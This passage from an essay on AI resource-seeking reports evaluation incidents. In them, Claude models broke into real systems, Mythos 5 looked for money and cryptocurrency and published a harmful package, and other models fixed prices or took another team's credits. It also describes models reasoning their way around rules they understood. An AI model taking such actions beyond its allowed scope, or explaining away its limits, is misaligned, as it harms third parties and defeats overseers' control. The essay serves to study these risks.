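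### Looking for money on the real internet

In four incidents at the AI company Anthropic, Claude models didn't make that distinction and broke into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

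In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of what had motivated the models. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to publish a harmful software package in a public repository. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. The phone number cost money, so it looked for money, including cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued.

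This is a real example of a system seeking money without being told to. The money was four steps away from its goal, and the model worked out each step itself. When it found another way to get an address, it went ahead without the money, as we would expect of an agent that wants money only as a means. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

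Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), put more weight on the faulty set-up and on the models' belief that everything was simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic finds that belief hard to excuse. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, it judged that 79% of them came from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the model was also reckless in pursuing its task.

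The instructions also contributed, since they didn't specify which computers the models were allowed to attack. The researchers replayed parts of the incident with an added reminder to stay within the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity could apparently outweigh an instruction, which looks more like habit than valuing resources for their own sake.

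In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning appeared during training but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding it. The search was about how the model reasoned about evidence, so it doesn't settle whether training also rewards gathering resources.

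### Does understanding the task prevent this?

Thorstad thinks evidence from small programs reveals little about language models. In a game that gives points for chests, a simple agent may learn to pursue keys instead, but a model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When he suggested hoarding them to GPT-4o, it replied that this would be inefficient because the points come from chests. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

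The 2026 results support him on the keys, since none of these studies found a language model that clearly kept gathering a resource after it stopped being useful. The models in *Instrumental Choices* almost never took a shortcut that didn't help. Varied training also worked as he would expect in the coin and shield games.

But a model can understand an objection and still act against it. In at least 69 of the 86 shortcut cases, the model had opened the relevant policy, or a document that mentioned the limits, before it acted. Anthropic notes that Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real repository would not be okay, then concluded that the repository was probably simulated. Understanding the rule seems to have helped it find a reason why the rule didn't apply.

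As in Thorstad's example of robbing a bank, much depends on an agent's other priorities. GLM-5.1 took another team's credits to complete its task and GPT-5.5 did not, although both could presumably have explained the policy. They differed in how much weight they gave the rules, which a test of understanding doesn't measure. Thorstad is still right that no known case comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity. Even in the worst of these incidents, the model was trying to finish an exercise people had set it.
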